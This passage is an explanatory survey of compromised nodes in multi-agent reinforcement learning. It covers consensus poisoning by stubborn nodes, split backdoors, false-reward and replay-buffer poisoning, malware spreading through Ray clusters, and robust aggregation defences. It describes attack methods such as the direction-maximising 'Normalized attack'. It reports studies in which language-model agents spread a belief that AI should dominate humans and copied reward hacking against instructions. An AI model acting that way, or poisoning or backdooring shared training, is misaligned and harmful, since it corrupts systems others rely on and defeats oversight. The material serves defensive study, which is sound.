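# Compromised Nodes in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Detection, Isolation and Rollback

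## What the system is made of and what counts as a compromised node

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Proposed uses include traffic lights, mobile-phone base stations, drone swarms and warehouse robots. The agents often run on separate machines, or nodes, which exchange messages, experience or model parameters as they train. An attacker who takes over one node gains that node's influence over the others. To remove the attacker, defenders have to detect that something is wrong with the node, isolate it, and restore the machines, data and learned parameters to a state from before the attack. Researchers have mostly studied these stages separately, some stages in MARL itself and others in federated learning, distributed computing or ordinary incident response.

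### From one agent to a team

Reinforcement learning with a single agent runs as a loop. The agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a numerical reward and its next observation. A warehouse robot might observe the nearest shelves, turn left, and earn a reward some minutes later when a parcel reaches the packing station. The agent is not told the right action at each step. Its feedback comes late, as Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and the agent has to work out which of its choices earned the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, written $\pi$. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights, the parameters $\theta$, to raise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor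 $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Policy gradient methods do this directly. They record some runs of the policy (rollouts, which list the observations, actions and rewards), use them to estimate the direction $\hat g$ in which reward increases, and take a small step in that direction: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \hat g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Value-based methods learn to estimate the total reward to expect after each possible action, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods combine the two, with a policy as the "actor" and a value estimate as the "critic". Deep value-based methods usually keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws random samples. New records replace old ones only once the buffer is full. All these methods compute the parameters from recorded experience, so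 someone who can change the records, or the gradient a node computes from them, can change the policy without touching the agent's program.

For a team that works towards a common goal, the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

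where $I$ is the set of agents and $S$ the set of states the environment can be in; $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$; $T$ gives the probability that the agents' joint action moves the environment from one state to another; $R$ is the one reward that the whole team receives for a joint action in a given state; $O_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ the probability of each combination of observations; $H$ is the number of steps in a run; and $\gamma$ is the discount factor again. Each agent has a local policy $\pi_i$ that maps its own history of actions and observations to its next action. No agent sees the full state.

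Two features of this definition make a compromised node hard to find. The team shares a single reward, so a drop in it doesn't identify the agent responsible. And an agent that learns from its own data treats its teammates as part of the environment, which keeps changing because, as Amato explains, the teammates are learning too. To that agent, a teammate under attack can look much like one that is still learning.

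The training algorithm uses the reward, but the policy does not take it as an input, so a trained agent can act where there is no reward, usually with its parameters fixed. An attack during training can alter what every agent learns, while an attack on a deployed team with fixed parameters can alter only what the agents do, though the harm may still be serious. Some teams learn while they work because they have no simulator or central learner, so they are open to both kinds of attack.

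### Three ways to organise training

The most common arrangement is a central learner with local execution. During training, the algorithm has access to the histories, actions and observations of all agents, often in a simulator, and sometimes to the true state as well. QMIX, a widely used method of this kind, gives each agent its own value network and feeds the networks' outputs into a "mixing network" that estimates the value of the team's joint action. After training, the mixing network is no longer needed, and each agent uses its own network to act on local information only. This arrangement places all trust in the central learner during training.

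Federated reinforcement learning replaces the central learner with a server that never receives the agents' raw experience. *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a training round in which the server broadcasts its current policy parameters to $K$ agents. Each agent runs that policy in its own environment, computes a gradient from the resulting rollouts and returns it. The server then combines the gradients and updates the policy. In the variant that Cheruiyot and colleagues describe, agents train locally for a while and send whole parameter vectors, which the server averages and sends back. The formula that combines the updates is called the aggregation rule. The design is meant to protect privacy, so that hospitals, for instance, could improve a treatment policy together without sharing patient records.

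In the setting of Fan and colleagues, each agent works in a separate copy of the environment and the agents do not communicate, so a bad node can hurt the others only through the gradient it returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learning in mobile networks, calls federated learning with separate environments horizontal. It contrasts this with a vertical case, in which the participants act in the same environment but each observes a different part of it. In the vertical case, a bad node can also affect the others through its actions, and results from the horizontal case do not cover those effects.

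The server has its own weakness. Jordan and Fan (2024), in *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, call it a single point of failure, and a third arrangement does without it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents*, place the agents on a communication graph that may change over time, where an edge means that two agents can exchange information. Each agent improves its policy by itself. For the critic, each agent first learns from its own reward and then makes a consensus update with its neighbours,

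$$w_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\, w_j ,$$

in which $w_j$ stands for the critic parameters of agent $j$, and the weights $c_{ij}$ are non-negative, add up to one, and are zero for agents that are not neighbours of $i$ (agent $i$ itself keeps a share). Repeated many times, this spreads what each agent has learned across the whole graph. Amato would rather call such methods "networked" than "fully decentralized", since the agents depend on communication throughout.

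Under the plain consensus update, bad estimates can spread through a system with no central controller just as good ones do, because each agent uses whatever its neighbours send. Zhang and colleagues list robustness against malicious attacks among the advantages of having no central controller, and they are right about attackers who plan to capture the controller.

### What passes between nodes

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes this traffic in a working system, which trained a language model of 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on machines contributed by volunteers around the world. The system trained one model rather than a team of agents, but a distributed MARL system would need similar infrastructure. The volunteers' machines, called "inference workers", ran the current policy on mathematics and programming problems and sent the rollouts back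 as files. Trainers under the organisers' control used the rollouts to compute new parameters, then sent out checkpoints (saved copies of the model) through relay servers that kept only the last five versions. Each worker reassembled the checkpoint from pieces and compared its checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, with the one the trainers had published.

Smaller messages coordinated the pool of machines. Each worker sent regular heartbeats to an orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and tracks which machines are running. A new worker could start only after the orchestrator had sent it a cryptographically signed invitation, and every contributor had a cryptographic address for signing its own transactions. An intruder who takes over a machine also gains credentials like these, and can use a copy of the worker's key to submit work under that worker's name, perhaps from a different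 computer.

Later systems route weights and rollouts differently. In *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the orchestrator collects rollouts, passes them to the trainer, and relays updated weights back to the workers. *AuroraRL* (2026) sends its distant workers only the changes to the weights, and keeps numbered versions of those changes in the same store as the returned rollouts. Because weights flow from the trainer to the workers and rollouts flow back, a compromised worker can influence the others only through the rollouts it submits, which the trainer may reject. A compromised trainer, or a compromised orchestrator that relays the weights, can alter the weights that every worker receives.

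Agents that share an environment can also affect one another through it, without a network connection. Ordinary network security has no counterpart to this channel. A robot that parks across an aisle changes what nearby robots observe, which routes they can take and what reward the team earns. Its actions also end up in its teammates' rollouts, and so in their training data.

### Three layers of compromise

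A node counts as compromised if an attacker influences its machine, its learned state or its behaviour.

Compromise at the machine layer takes the familiar forms of malware, stolen credentials and altered software. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a live case from November 2025, in which attackers exploited a known flaw in Ray, an open-source framework that many AI systems run on, to seize computing clusters and turn them into a self-spreading botnet. Such malware need not interfere with learning, because an intruder who only wants the processors may leave every gradient correct.

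The learned state consists of the parameters, the replay buffer and the checkpoints made from them. An attacker can poison it by submitting false gradients or false experience, or can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Unlike the machine layer, the learned state can be damaged on a node that was never broken into. If a healthy robot averages its parameters with those of a poisoned neighbour, it takes on some of the attacker's changes, even though a virus scanner would find nothing wrong with its machine.

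At the behaviour layer, the attacker controls what the agent does. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) models an adversary who replaces the victim's chosen action with another at every step. An attacker can also control the victim's actions indirectly, by altering its observations. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) left the victim's policy unchanged. They first trained an adversarial policy to find the action that would harm the team most, then made small changes to the victim's observations until its own network chose that action. As Kazari and colleagues point out, teammates can perceive either attack only through the victim's actions, so they cannot tell which one is happening.

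Each layer can be compromised separately, so cleaning one can leave another compromised. If an engineer wipes an infected robot, reinstalls its software and then loads its most recent parameters, the malware is gone but the robot is running poisoned parameters again. If the engineer instead restores an old, sound checkpoint on a machine that still has the malware, the intruder can repeat the attack. Sound parameters will also drift if training resumes from a replay buffer that still contains false records. In the attack by Lin and colleagues, only the data reaching the victim would show signs of tampering, so inspecting its software and parameters would reveal nothing. A rollback, the return to an earlier state believed to be clean, therefore has to specify which parts of the system it restores.

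### Crashed nodes and Byzantine nodes

When a node crashes, it goes silent, and the other nodes can notice this and carry on without it. In a Byzantine fault, which is harder to handle, a component keeps running and gives conflicting information to different parts of the system. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gave this fault its name. It describes an army whose generals must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors who may do anything.

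A node that can lie is much harder to handle than one that crashes, as the smallest case shows. A commander and two lieutenants have to agree on whether to attack or retreat, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages either way, so no rule for interpreting them can be right in both situations. Lamport and colleagues show that with ordinary messages agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, but that unforgeable signatures remove this limit. Silence is easier to handle because they assume that the receiver can detect a missing message and substitute a default order.

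In federated reinforcement learning, a Byzantine node is one that may return any vector in place of its gradient. Fan and colleagues add that it need not do so in every round, that the server does not know when a node becomes Byzantine, and that random hardware failures count as well as attacks. Their method tolerates any share of such nodes below one half, a looser limit than requiring two-thirds of nodes to be loyal. The setting is easier, though, because a trustworthy server sends every node the same parameters and the nodes do not have to agree with each other.

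"Byzantine" describes a worst-case assumption about what a node sends, whatever the cause, whereas "compromised" means that an attacker has influence over the node. A robot with a failing memory chip can be Byzantine without any attacker, and a node whose malware only steals processor time is compromised even though its updates are still good. A defence proved against Byzantine nodes covers whatever a compromised node may send, as long as few enough nodes are bad. How many nodes will be bad is an empirical question. Lin and colleagues assume one, arguing that an attacker in a real distributed system may well be able to get into a single node but not all of them.

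### A warehouse with one infected robot

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and Albrecht, 2022) studies warehouses in which dozens of mobile robots and human pickers collect items together. A manager agent assigns goals to the workers, and all of them train towards a common objective, such as the number of items picked per hour. Suppose instead that a smaller fleet of twenty robots, with no manager, shares one floor and one reward. Each robot runs a copy of a shared policy and keeps training it while it works. In every round, each robot exchanges parameters with four others by a consensus update. The system saves a checkpoint every 100 rounds.

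This is close to the networked arrangement of Zhang and colleagues, except that the robots average their whole policy and not just a critic. An attacker can use both routes to the rest of the fleet, because a robot influences its four neighbours through the parameters it sends and any nearby robot through the way it drives.

The contamination window is the time during which a compromised node's output still reaches the other nodes. If malware infects robot 7 at round 340 and a detector flags it at round 520, the window opens at round 340 and closes only when somebody isolates the robot by ignoring its updates, disconnecting it or taking it off the floor. From the alarm alone, the operators cannot tell when the infection began or whether the fault lies in the robot's software, parameters or sensor data.

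## How one compromised node harms the others

In the warehouse example, robot 7 affects the rest of the fleet through its driving and the parameters it sends. In other systems, a compromised node can also harm others through messages between agents, pooled experience, and the shared credentials, services and files that let malware spread between machines. Depending on the route, the harm can end as soon as someone removes the compromised node or remain in machines that the attacker never entered.

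### Actions that disturb teammates

A compromised node can harm a healthy one through its actions. The healthy node correctly observes the bad action, such as a robot parked across an aisle, but its policy must then act in a situation that training rarely or never covered.

In 2020, Lin and colleagues measured this effect on a team of five agents trained with QMIX. The team fought an identical computer-controlled team in StarCraft II, a strategy game used as a research benchmark. Altering one agent's observations, with every policy fixed, cut the team's average reward from 20 to 9.4 and its win rate from about 99% to zero. Each observation had 96 features between −1 and 1, and the alterations added up to 8.3 on average. Controlling the agent's actions directly did hardly any more damage.

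In the replays, the attacked agent usually walked away and hid until its team was nearly beaten, then approached the enemy and was killed. Sometimes it lured teammates with it. But much of the harm probably came from the team being one fighter short. The battle was evenly matched, so even simple attacks were effective. The team won 3.4% of its games when Lin and colleagues made the agent act at random, and 1% when they made it choose the action its own network rated lowest, which also sent it into hiding.

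In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Liu, McCalmon and colleagues took over one agent's actions in three simulated tasks, again with every policy frozen. Their most damaging method overall attacked when the agent's own policy strongly preferred one action. Used at every step, it cut the team's reward by 33% in a navigation task, by 85% to 87% in a game of deception and by 84% to 89.6% in a three-against-three StarCraft II battle. Attacking in only a quarter of the steps cut the StarCraft win rate from 95.5% to 18%. An attacker who had to infer the policies by watching the agents did about as well as one who knew them.

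The navigation task shows the smallest loss but gives better evidence that the teammates themselves perform worse. Three agents try to cover three landmarks, and without an attack they occupy 1.61 of them on average. If the compromised agent only stopped contributing its third, the other two would still occupy about 1.07. Under an attack that Liu and colleagues designed to push teammates away from their normal behaviour, the team occupied 0.49. In one replay, the compromised agent left a landmark just before a teammate arrived, and the teammate spent the rest of the episode standing between two empty landmarks.

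One compromised agent can make even a large team lose. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one "traitor" in a team of eleven. The team had won every test game before, but with the traitor it won at most two of 32.

These experiments are several years old and used games, so they give little idea of how much a warehouse or a mobile network would lose. They also leave out learning. The teammates' parameters were fixed, so an attack in one game had no effect on the next. A team that keeps learning would train on the disrupted runs. The warehouse robots might learn to avoid an aisle that robot 7 used to block, and keep avoiding it after robot 7 was gone.

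### False messages and copied behaviour

When trained agents communicate, each message is another input to the receiver's policy network, so a false message works much like an altered observation. If the network's parameters are fixed, the effect lasts at most until the end of the run, when each agent starts a new history.

Agents built on language models differ here because they can keep notes. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six such agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to spread a belief. That agent could only send direct messages. In one run it wrote to the others about protecting whales. They replied, discussed the subject among themselves, started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files. An agent loses its conversation when a session ends, but its next session can still read the memory file, so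 the belief can outlast both the conversation and the agent that introduced it.

How far a belief spread depended on the model and the content. The harmful idea that AI systems should dominate humans took hold in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless beliefs spread more widely. Beliefs seldom spread to the rest of the team when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to pass them on. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues had bred their messages over many generations to spread well, so the experiments tested what a determined attacker could do.

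An agent can also pass on a habit without trying to persuade anyone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the faulty test, but 7% of the agents working alone cheated in this way. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Once that record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

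Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating if the honest ones kept silent, and 12% if honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating spread without malware, a stolen password or any change to a model's weights. Its spread depended on the model. The network experiment used only GPT-5.6 Luna, while in a smaller experiment Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat.

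The copied habit faded more easily than the planted beliefs. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of a copied habit, but a belief that agents have written into their files will come back unless someone also cleans the files.

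### Poisoned parameters

A node that averages parameters incorporates part of everything it receives, whereas an agent may ignore a message. Suppose three nodes each hold one number, and in every round each node replaces its number with the average of all three. Two honest nodes start at 0 and the third starts at 1. If the third node averages too, all three hold 0.333 after one round and stay there.

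Suppose instead that the third node ignores the others and stays at 1. The honest nodes move to $(0+0+1)/3 = 0.333$, then to $(0.333+0.333+1)/3 = 0.556$, then to 0.704, and after ten rounds they hold about 0.983. After $k$ rounds their value is

$$x_k = 1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k ,$$

which approaches 1. Being in the majority does not help the honest nodes, because they give way in every round and the stubborn node never does. A larger network only slows the process. If twenty nodes all average with one another and one is stubborn, the gap closes by 5% a round, and the honest nodes pass the halfway point in round 14. Aggregation rules that trim extreme values or take medians can limit the pull of a single node, but the plain average has no such limit.

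In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved the corresponding result for the networked learning algorithm of Zhang and colleagues. In the version they study, each agent sees only its own reward, but the honest agents want to maximise the team's average. Agent $i$ therefore keeps parameters $\lambda^i$ to estimate the team's average reward, as well as its critic parameters $v^i$. The consensus update applies to both. The attacker, agent $j$, runs the same learning steps with a reward of its choosing but skips the consensus averaging.

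The first theorem holds the policies fixed. With probability one, the parameters of all agents then converge to the same $\lambda$ and $v$, which are the unique solutions of

$$F^\top D^{s,a}\big(\hat R^{j} - F\lambda\big) = 0, \qquad \Phi^\top D^{s}\big(\hat R^{j}_\theta + \gamma P_\theta \Phi v - \Phi v\big) = 0 .$$

Here $F$ and $\Phi$ contain the features the agents use to build their estimates, the matrices $D$ weight each situation by how often it occurs, and $P_\theta$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the current policies. $\hat R^{j}$ is the attacker's average reward for each state and joint action, and $\hat R^{j}_\theta$ is its average reward in each state under the current policies. The first equation makes $\lambda$ the best fit to the attacker's reward, the second makes $v$ the matching value estimate, and neither includes the honest agents' rewards.

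The proof has three steps. First, all parameters stay bounded. Second, the attacker's parameters converge to the values they would reach if it were learning alone, because it uses nothing from the other agents. Third, the averaging removes all disagreement between the agents, so the others converge to the attacker's values. A second theorem lets the policies change as well, but more slowly than the critics. Each honest agent then improves its policy using a critic that measures the attacker's reward, and the network converges to policies that locally maximise the attacker's objective, up to approximation error.

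Under the theorem, the honest agents eventually lose their influence on the result, even though they keep learning from their own rewards. This happens because the theorem requires learning steps that shrink towards zero, while the averaging weights stay above a fixed minimum. In the three-node example, if each honest node moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way back towards 0 before every round of averaging, the honest nodes settle at $1/(1+2\alpha)$, which is 0.83 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.98 for $\alpha = 0.01$. A system with constant learning steps would retain some of the honest nodes' influence.

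The proof also assumes exactly one attacker, critics that are linear in their features, and a communication graph that is connected on average. Figura and colleagues simulated a nonlinear case, in which five neural-network agents each had to reach a target cell on a six-by-six grid. After 200 episodes of training without an attacker, all five reached their targets. When one of the agents was an attacker, only that agent reached its target. The attacker's reward depended only on its own position and collisions, so the simulation shows that the honest agents failed at their own goals more clearly than it shows that they worked toward the attacker's.

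Disconnecting the stubborn node after round ten stops it from pulling the two honest nodes any further, but averaging with each other leaves them both at 0.983. Only their own learning can bring them back, and that takes a long time if their learning steps have already become small.

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can plant a backdoor instead of changing the whole policy. In *Your Neighbors Know*, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) tested this in a 16-node network with no central server, using image classification rather than reinforcement learning. The nodes learned to sort small photographs into ten classes by training on their own pictures and averaging models with their neighbours. One attacker trained its model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a picture contained a particular patch. Without a defence, the patch fooled the honest nodes' models in over 60% of cases on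 average, and in over 80% for the attacker's direct neighbours.

The attackers in these experiments ignored incoming updates so that averaging would not dilute the backdoor, which makes them stubborn nodes like the one in the example. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. With two attackers and moderately uneven data, accuracy was 43%, compared with 55% when an ideal defence rejected only the attackers' updates. An operator who knew what accuracy to expect might have become suspicious.

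*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that splits a backdoor among several attackers. Each agent trains in its own environment, and the agents then average their action probabilities to form a shared policy. The attackers look for directions in which observations hardly vary during normal play and divide these among themselves. Each then trains a policy that reacts to a trigger only in its own directions. In the paper's maze example, a hidden obstacle blocks the shortest path. One attacker learns about the left half of the obstacle and another about the right half. Neither finds the path fully blocked, so each policy looks nearly normal, but a benign agent that learns from both takes the longer route.

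In the Atari games Breakout and Seaquest, agents with the assembled backdoor scored much lower when the trigger was present, about as low as under an earlier attack that did not split the backdoor. These experiments compare game scores, so they are stronger evidence that the fragments work than that they are harder to detect. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than the title suggests. It bounds the difference between the assembled policy and the intended backdoor by $2LB$, where $L$ measures how sharply the policy can change with its input and $B$ bounds the size of the triggered observations. This bound doesn't shrink with more training or more attackers. Two sets of action probabilities cannot differ by more than 2 in total, so the bound is informative only if $LB$ is below 1.

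The backdoor stays in the healthy nodes' parameters after the attackers leave. It is hard to notice in ordinary runs because the trigger is absent. Further clean training may gradually remove it, but the reward does not penalise it because the trigger is absent there too.

### Poisoned experience

Where nodes pool their experience, a compromised node can submit records of things that did not happen, or true records with false rewards.

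Guo and colleagues tested false rewards on QMIX and on MAPPO, a widely used actor-critic method for teams. In each training episode, they reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards. Teams that had won 97% to 100% of their StarCraft battles now won none. The replays show that so few changes sufficed because the largest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, so the learner was punished for the actions that win battles. Most of the resulting teams ran away, and on average they killed fewer than 0.2 enemies per game.

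This attack changed the single reward that the central learner used for the whole team. A compromised node that supplies only part of the experience could falsify only that part, and the experiment does not show how much harm that would do. In decentralised training of a language model, such a node would be a worker that submits malicious completions.

False records can affect training even after the node that submitted them is isolated, for as long as they stay in the replay buffer. Suppose the warehouse robots pooled their experience in a buffer that holds the last 1,000 rounds, and robot 7 submitted false records from round 340 until its isolation at round 520. With twenty robots contributing equally, its records would make up 5% of the experience from those 180 rounds, or 0.9% of a full buffer. The learner would still be drawing on some of them almost until round 1,520, a thousand rounds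 after the robot's isolation. Deleting them sooner is simple if every record is labelled with the node that made it, but hard otherwise. Deletion also doesn't undo the records' earlier effect on the learner's parameters.

### Malware that moves between machines

Malware can reach other nodes without taking part in the learning. It spreads through what the machines share, such as a scheduler that can run programs on all of them, a common drive, or passwords that open several services. The attacks on clusters running Ray, which reinforcement learning systems also use, are an example. Oligo Security, which sells protection for such systems, reported a first wave in March 2024, and another followed in November 2025.

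Lumelsky and Elbaz report that in the second wave, intruders with one foothold in a cluster could run malware on all its active machines by submitting the job to Ray's own scheduler. One cluster had more than a thousand machines. The intruders mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Some of their malware used only about 60% of the processors and hid its GPU use from Ray's monitoring, so an operator checking the dashboard could have thought the machines were idle.

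The intruders also found credentials for databases and cloud services. One server had access to a shared drive with 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the internet could reach, up from a few thousand at the time of the first wave. The count doesn't measure how many were infected, and some of the servers were decoys.

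Ray's maintainers never patched the flaw behind both waves, because they consider the behaviour a design feature that is safe inside a closed network. Attackers have since targeted a second flaw. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Paganini, 18 August 2026) reports that it affects versions before 2.52.0. It can let an outsider run commands on the machine without logging in, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal bodies three days to fix it.

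Removing the malicious program does not end this kind of compromise. On machines compromised in the 2025 wave, a scheduled task downloaded and ran the malware again every 15 minutes. The intruders had also added their own access key to the administrator's account, so they could log in even if the owner fixed the original vulnerability. When GitLab deleted the account the intruders used to distribute their software, they opened one on GitHub within days.

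Stolen credentials last longest because they keep working until somebody revokes them. In a learning system, an intruder who has lost access to the machine might still use them to replace a stored checkpoint. Lumelsky and Elbaz report access to models and the possibility of theft, but no tampering with training.

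## Combining updates so that a bad node has limited influence

In the three-node example, one stubborn node pulled the other two to its own value because plain averaging counted that value in full in every round. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with a formula that limits how far a few nodes can move the result. The rule works from the first round, before anyone suspects an attack, and without anyone having to identify the bad node.

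### Four rules and five numbers

Suppose $n$ nodes send vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, such as gradients, with one entry for each parameter of the policy. The ordinary rule is the mean,

$$\bar x = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i .$$

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each entry separately, $\mathrm{med}(x)_k = \mathrm{median}(x_{1,k}, \dots, x_{n,k})$. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. It sorts the values as $x_{(1),k} \le \dots \le x_{(n),k}$, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

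$$\mathrm{trim}_f(x)_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(i),k} .$$

Distance-based rules compare whole vectors. The medoid is the submitted vector with the smallest total distance to all the others,

$$\mathrm{medoid}(x) = \arg\min_{y \in \{x_1,\dots,x_n\}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y \rVert .$$

Krum, a well-known relative, counts only the distances to a vector's nearest neighbours.

Suppose five nodes report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −20 for one parameter, and the last node is bad. The mean is −3.2, so the server would move the parameter in the wrong direction. The median is 1.0, the trimmed mean with $f=1$ is 0.967, and the medoid is 1.0. If the fourth node also turns bad and sends −20, the mean falls to −7.4 and the trimmed mean, still with $f=1$, falls to −6.033, while the median and the medoid are both 0.9.

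| Rule | One bad node | Two bad nodes | Bad nodes tolerated among $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.2 | −7.4 | none |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.9 | fewer than $n/2$ |
| Trimmed mean, $f=1$ | 0.967 | −6.03 | up to $f$, with $2f < n$ |
| Medoid | 1.0 | 0.9 | fewer than $n/2$ |

A single attacker who knows the other values can set the mean to any target $t$ by sending $5t-4$, because the four honest values add up to 4. With the trimmed mean, the same attacker can only set the result between 0.967 and 1.033, and sending −20 has no more effect than sending 0.9.

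The median tolerates any minority of bad nodes because the middle value is always either honest or between two honest values. The same is true of every value the trimmed mean keeps, as long as no more than $f$ nodes are bad. A bad value survives the trimming only if $f$ values are cut on each side of it, and since there are at most $f-1$ other bad nodes, each side must include an honest value. The operators have to choose $f$ in advance, and the −6.03 in the table is the result of setting it too low.

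*Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation* (Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, 2022) considers the worst case for the medoid, in which all healthy vectors sit at one point and all bad ones at another, a distance $m$ away. A healthy vector's total distance to the others is then $m$ times the number of bad nodes, and a bad vector's is $m$ times the number of healthy ones. The medoid is the vector with the smallest total distance, so it is a healthy one whenever healthy nodes are in the majority.

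The medoid discards every vector but one. Bhowmick and colleagues also propose a soft version, a weighted average in which a vector's weight falls exponentially with its total distance to the others. They tested both in networks of eight agents, each learning to control its own simulated robot, while an attacker altered the parameters that one agent sent to another. The soft medoid gave the highest average reward under both attacks they designed. However, half of the agents had only one neighbour. If that neighbour is compromised, the agent has one good vector and one bad one, with no majority to rely on.

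### What reinforcement learning adds

The honest values in the example were close together, but gradients from reinforcement learning are often much noisier, because each comes from a limited number of random runs. Suppose the four honest nodes report 3.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.0. Their mean is still 1.0. When the fifth node sends −20, the trimmed mean drops to 0.33, and the median and the medoid both drop to 0, which cancels the update. The attacker could get the same result by sending −1.5, which looks like an ordinary report from a noisy node.

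The errors can also build up, because nodes in reinforcement learning collect new rollouts with the current policy. A small push in one round changes what they observe in the next, whereas in supervised learning the honest nodes' data stay the same whatever the model does. A policy that has drifted away from the good actions produces few examples of them, so the honest nodes compute correct gradients from poor data.

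Honest nodes may also disagree because their environments or rewards differ. If one robot serves the cold store and the others serve dry goods, an unusual update could come from the cold-store robot or from an attacker. More data reduces disagreement caused by noise, but not disagreement caused by these differences.

### An attack on direction and a vote among policies

A server with a small vetted dataset can use it to compute a reference direction, then turn and rescale each incoming update towards that direction. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose this method in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*. It relaxes the usual limit on the share of bad nodes, though they tested it on image classification.

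Fan and colleagues use a similar method for reinforcement learning. The server computes a median of the updates and averages those that roughly match it in direction and length. It then combines this average with a gradient from rollouts it has collected itself.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way past this defence. Earlier attacks tried to move the combined update as far as possible, but a longer step in the right direction does little harm. Their "Normalized attack" maximises the change in direction instead:

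$$\max \left\lVert \frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert} \right\rVert ,$$

where $g$ is the combined update without the attack and $\hat g$ the combined update with it. The attacker starts from $g$ scaled to length one and adds a multiple of a vector that points against the average update in every coordinate. By running the server's rule on its own computer, it adjusts the multiple for as long as the angle keeps growing. It then keeps the direction and tunes the length of the malicious update in the same way.

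With nine attackers among 30 agents, this attack cut the reward of Fan and colleagues' method from 500 to 101.4 in Cart Pole, a simple balancing task. Attackers who knew only their own updates still cut it to 242.6. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, the reward under the coordinate-wise median fell from 219.3 to −33.3. The attacker has to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

As a defence, Fang and colleagues train several policies instead of one. The server sorts the agents into $K$ groups by a hash of their identifiers, and each group trains its own policy using a robust aggregation rule. A deployed agent runs all $K$ policies. If the actions are discrete, it takes the action with the most votes. For continuous actions, it takes the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the proposed actions.

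The guarantee for discrete actions comes from counting votes. A bad agent can spoil only its own group, and a spoiled group can at most move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winning action $x$ would get $v_x$ votes in a given state without an attack, and the runner-up $y$ would get $v_y$, the choice cannot change as long as the number of bad agents is at most

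$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{v_x - v_y - \mathbf 1[y<x]}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

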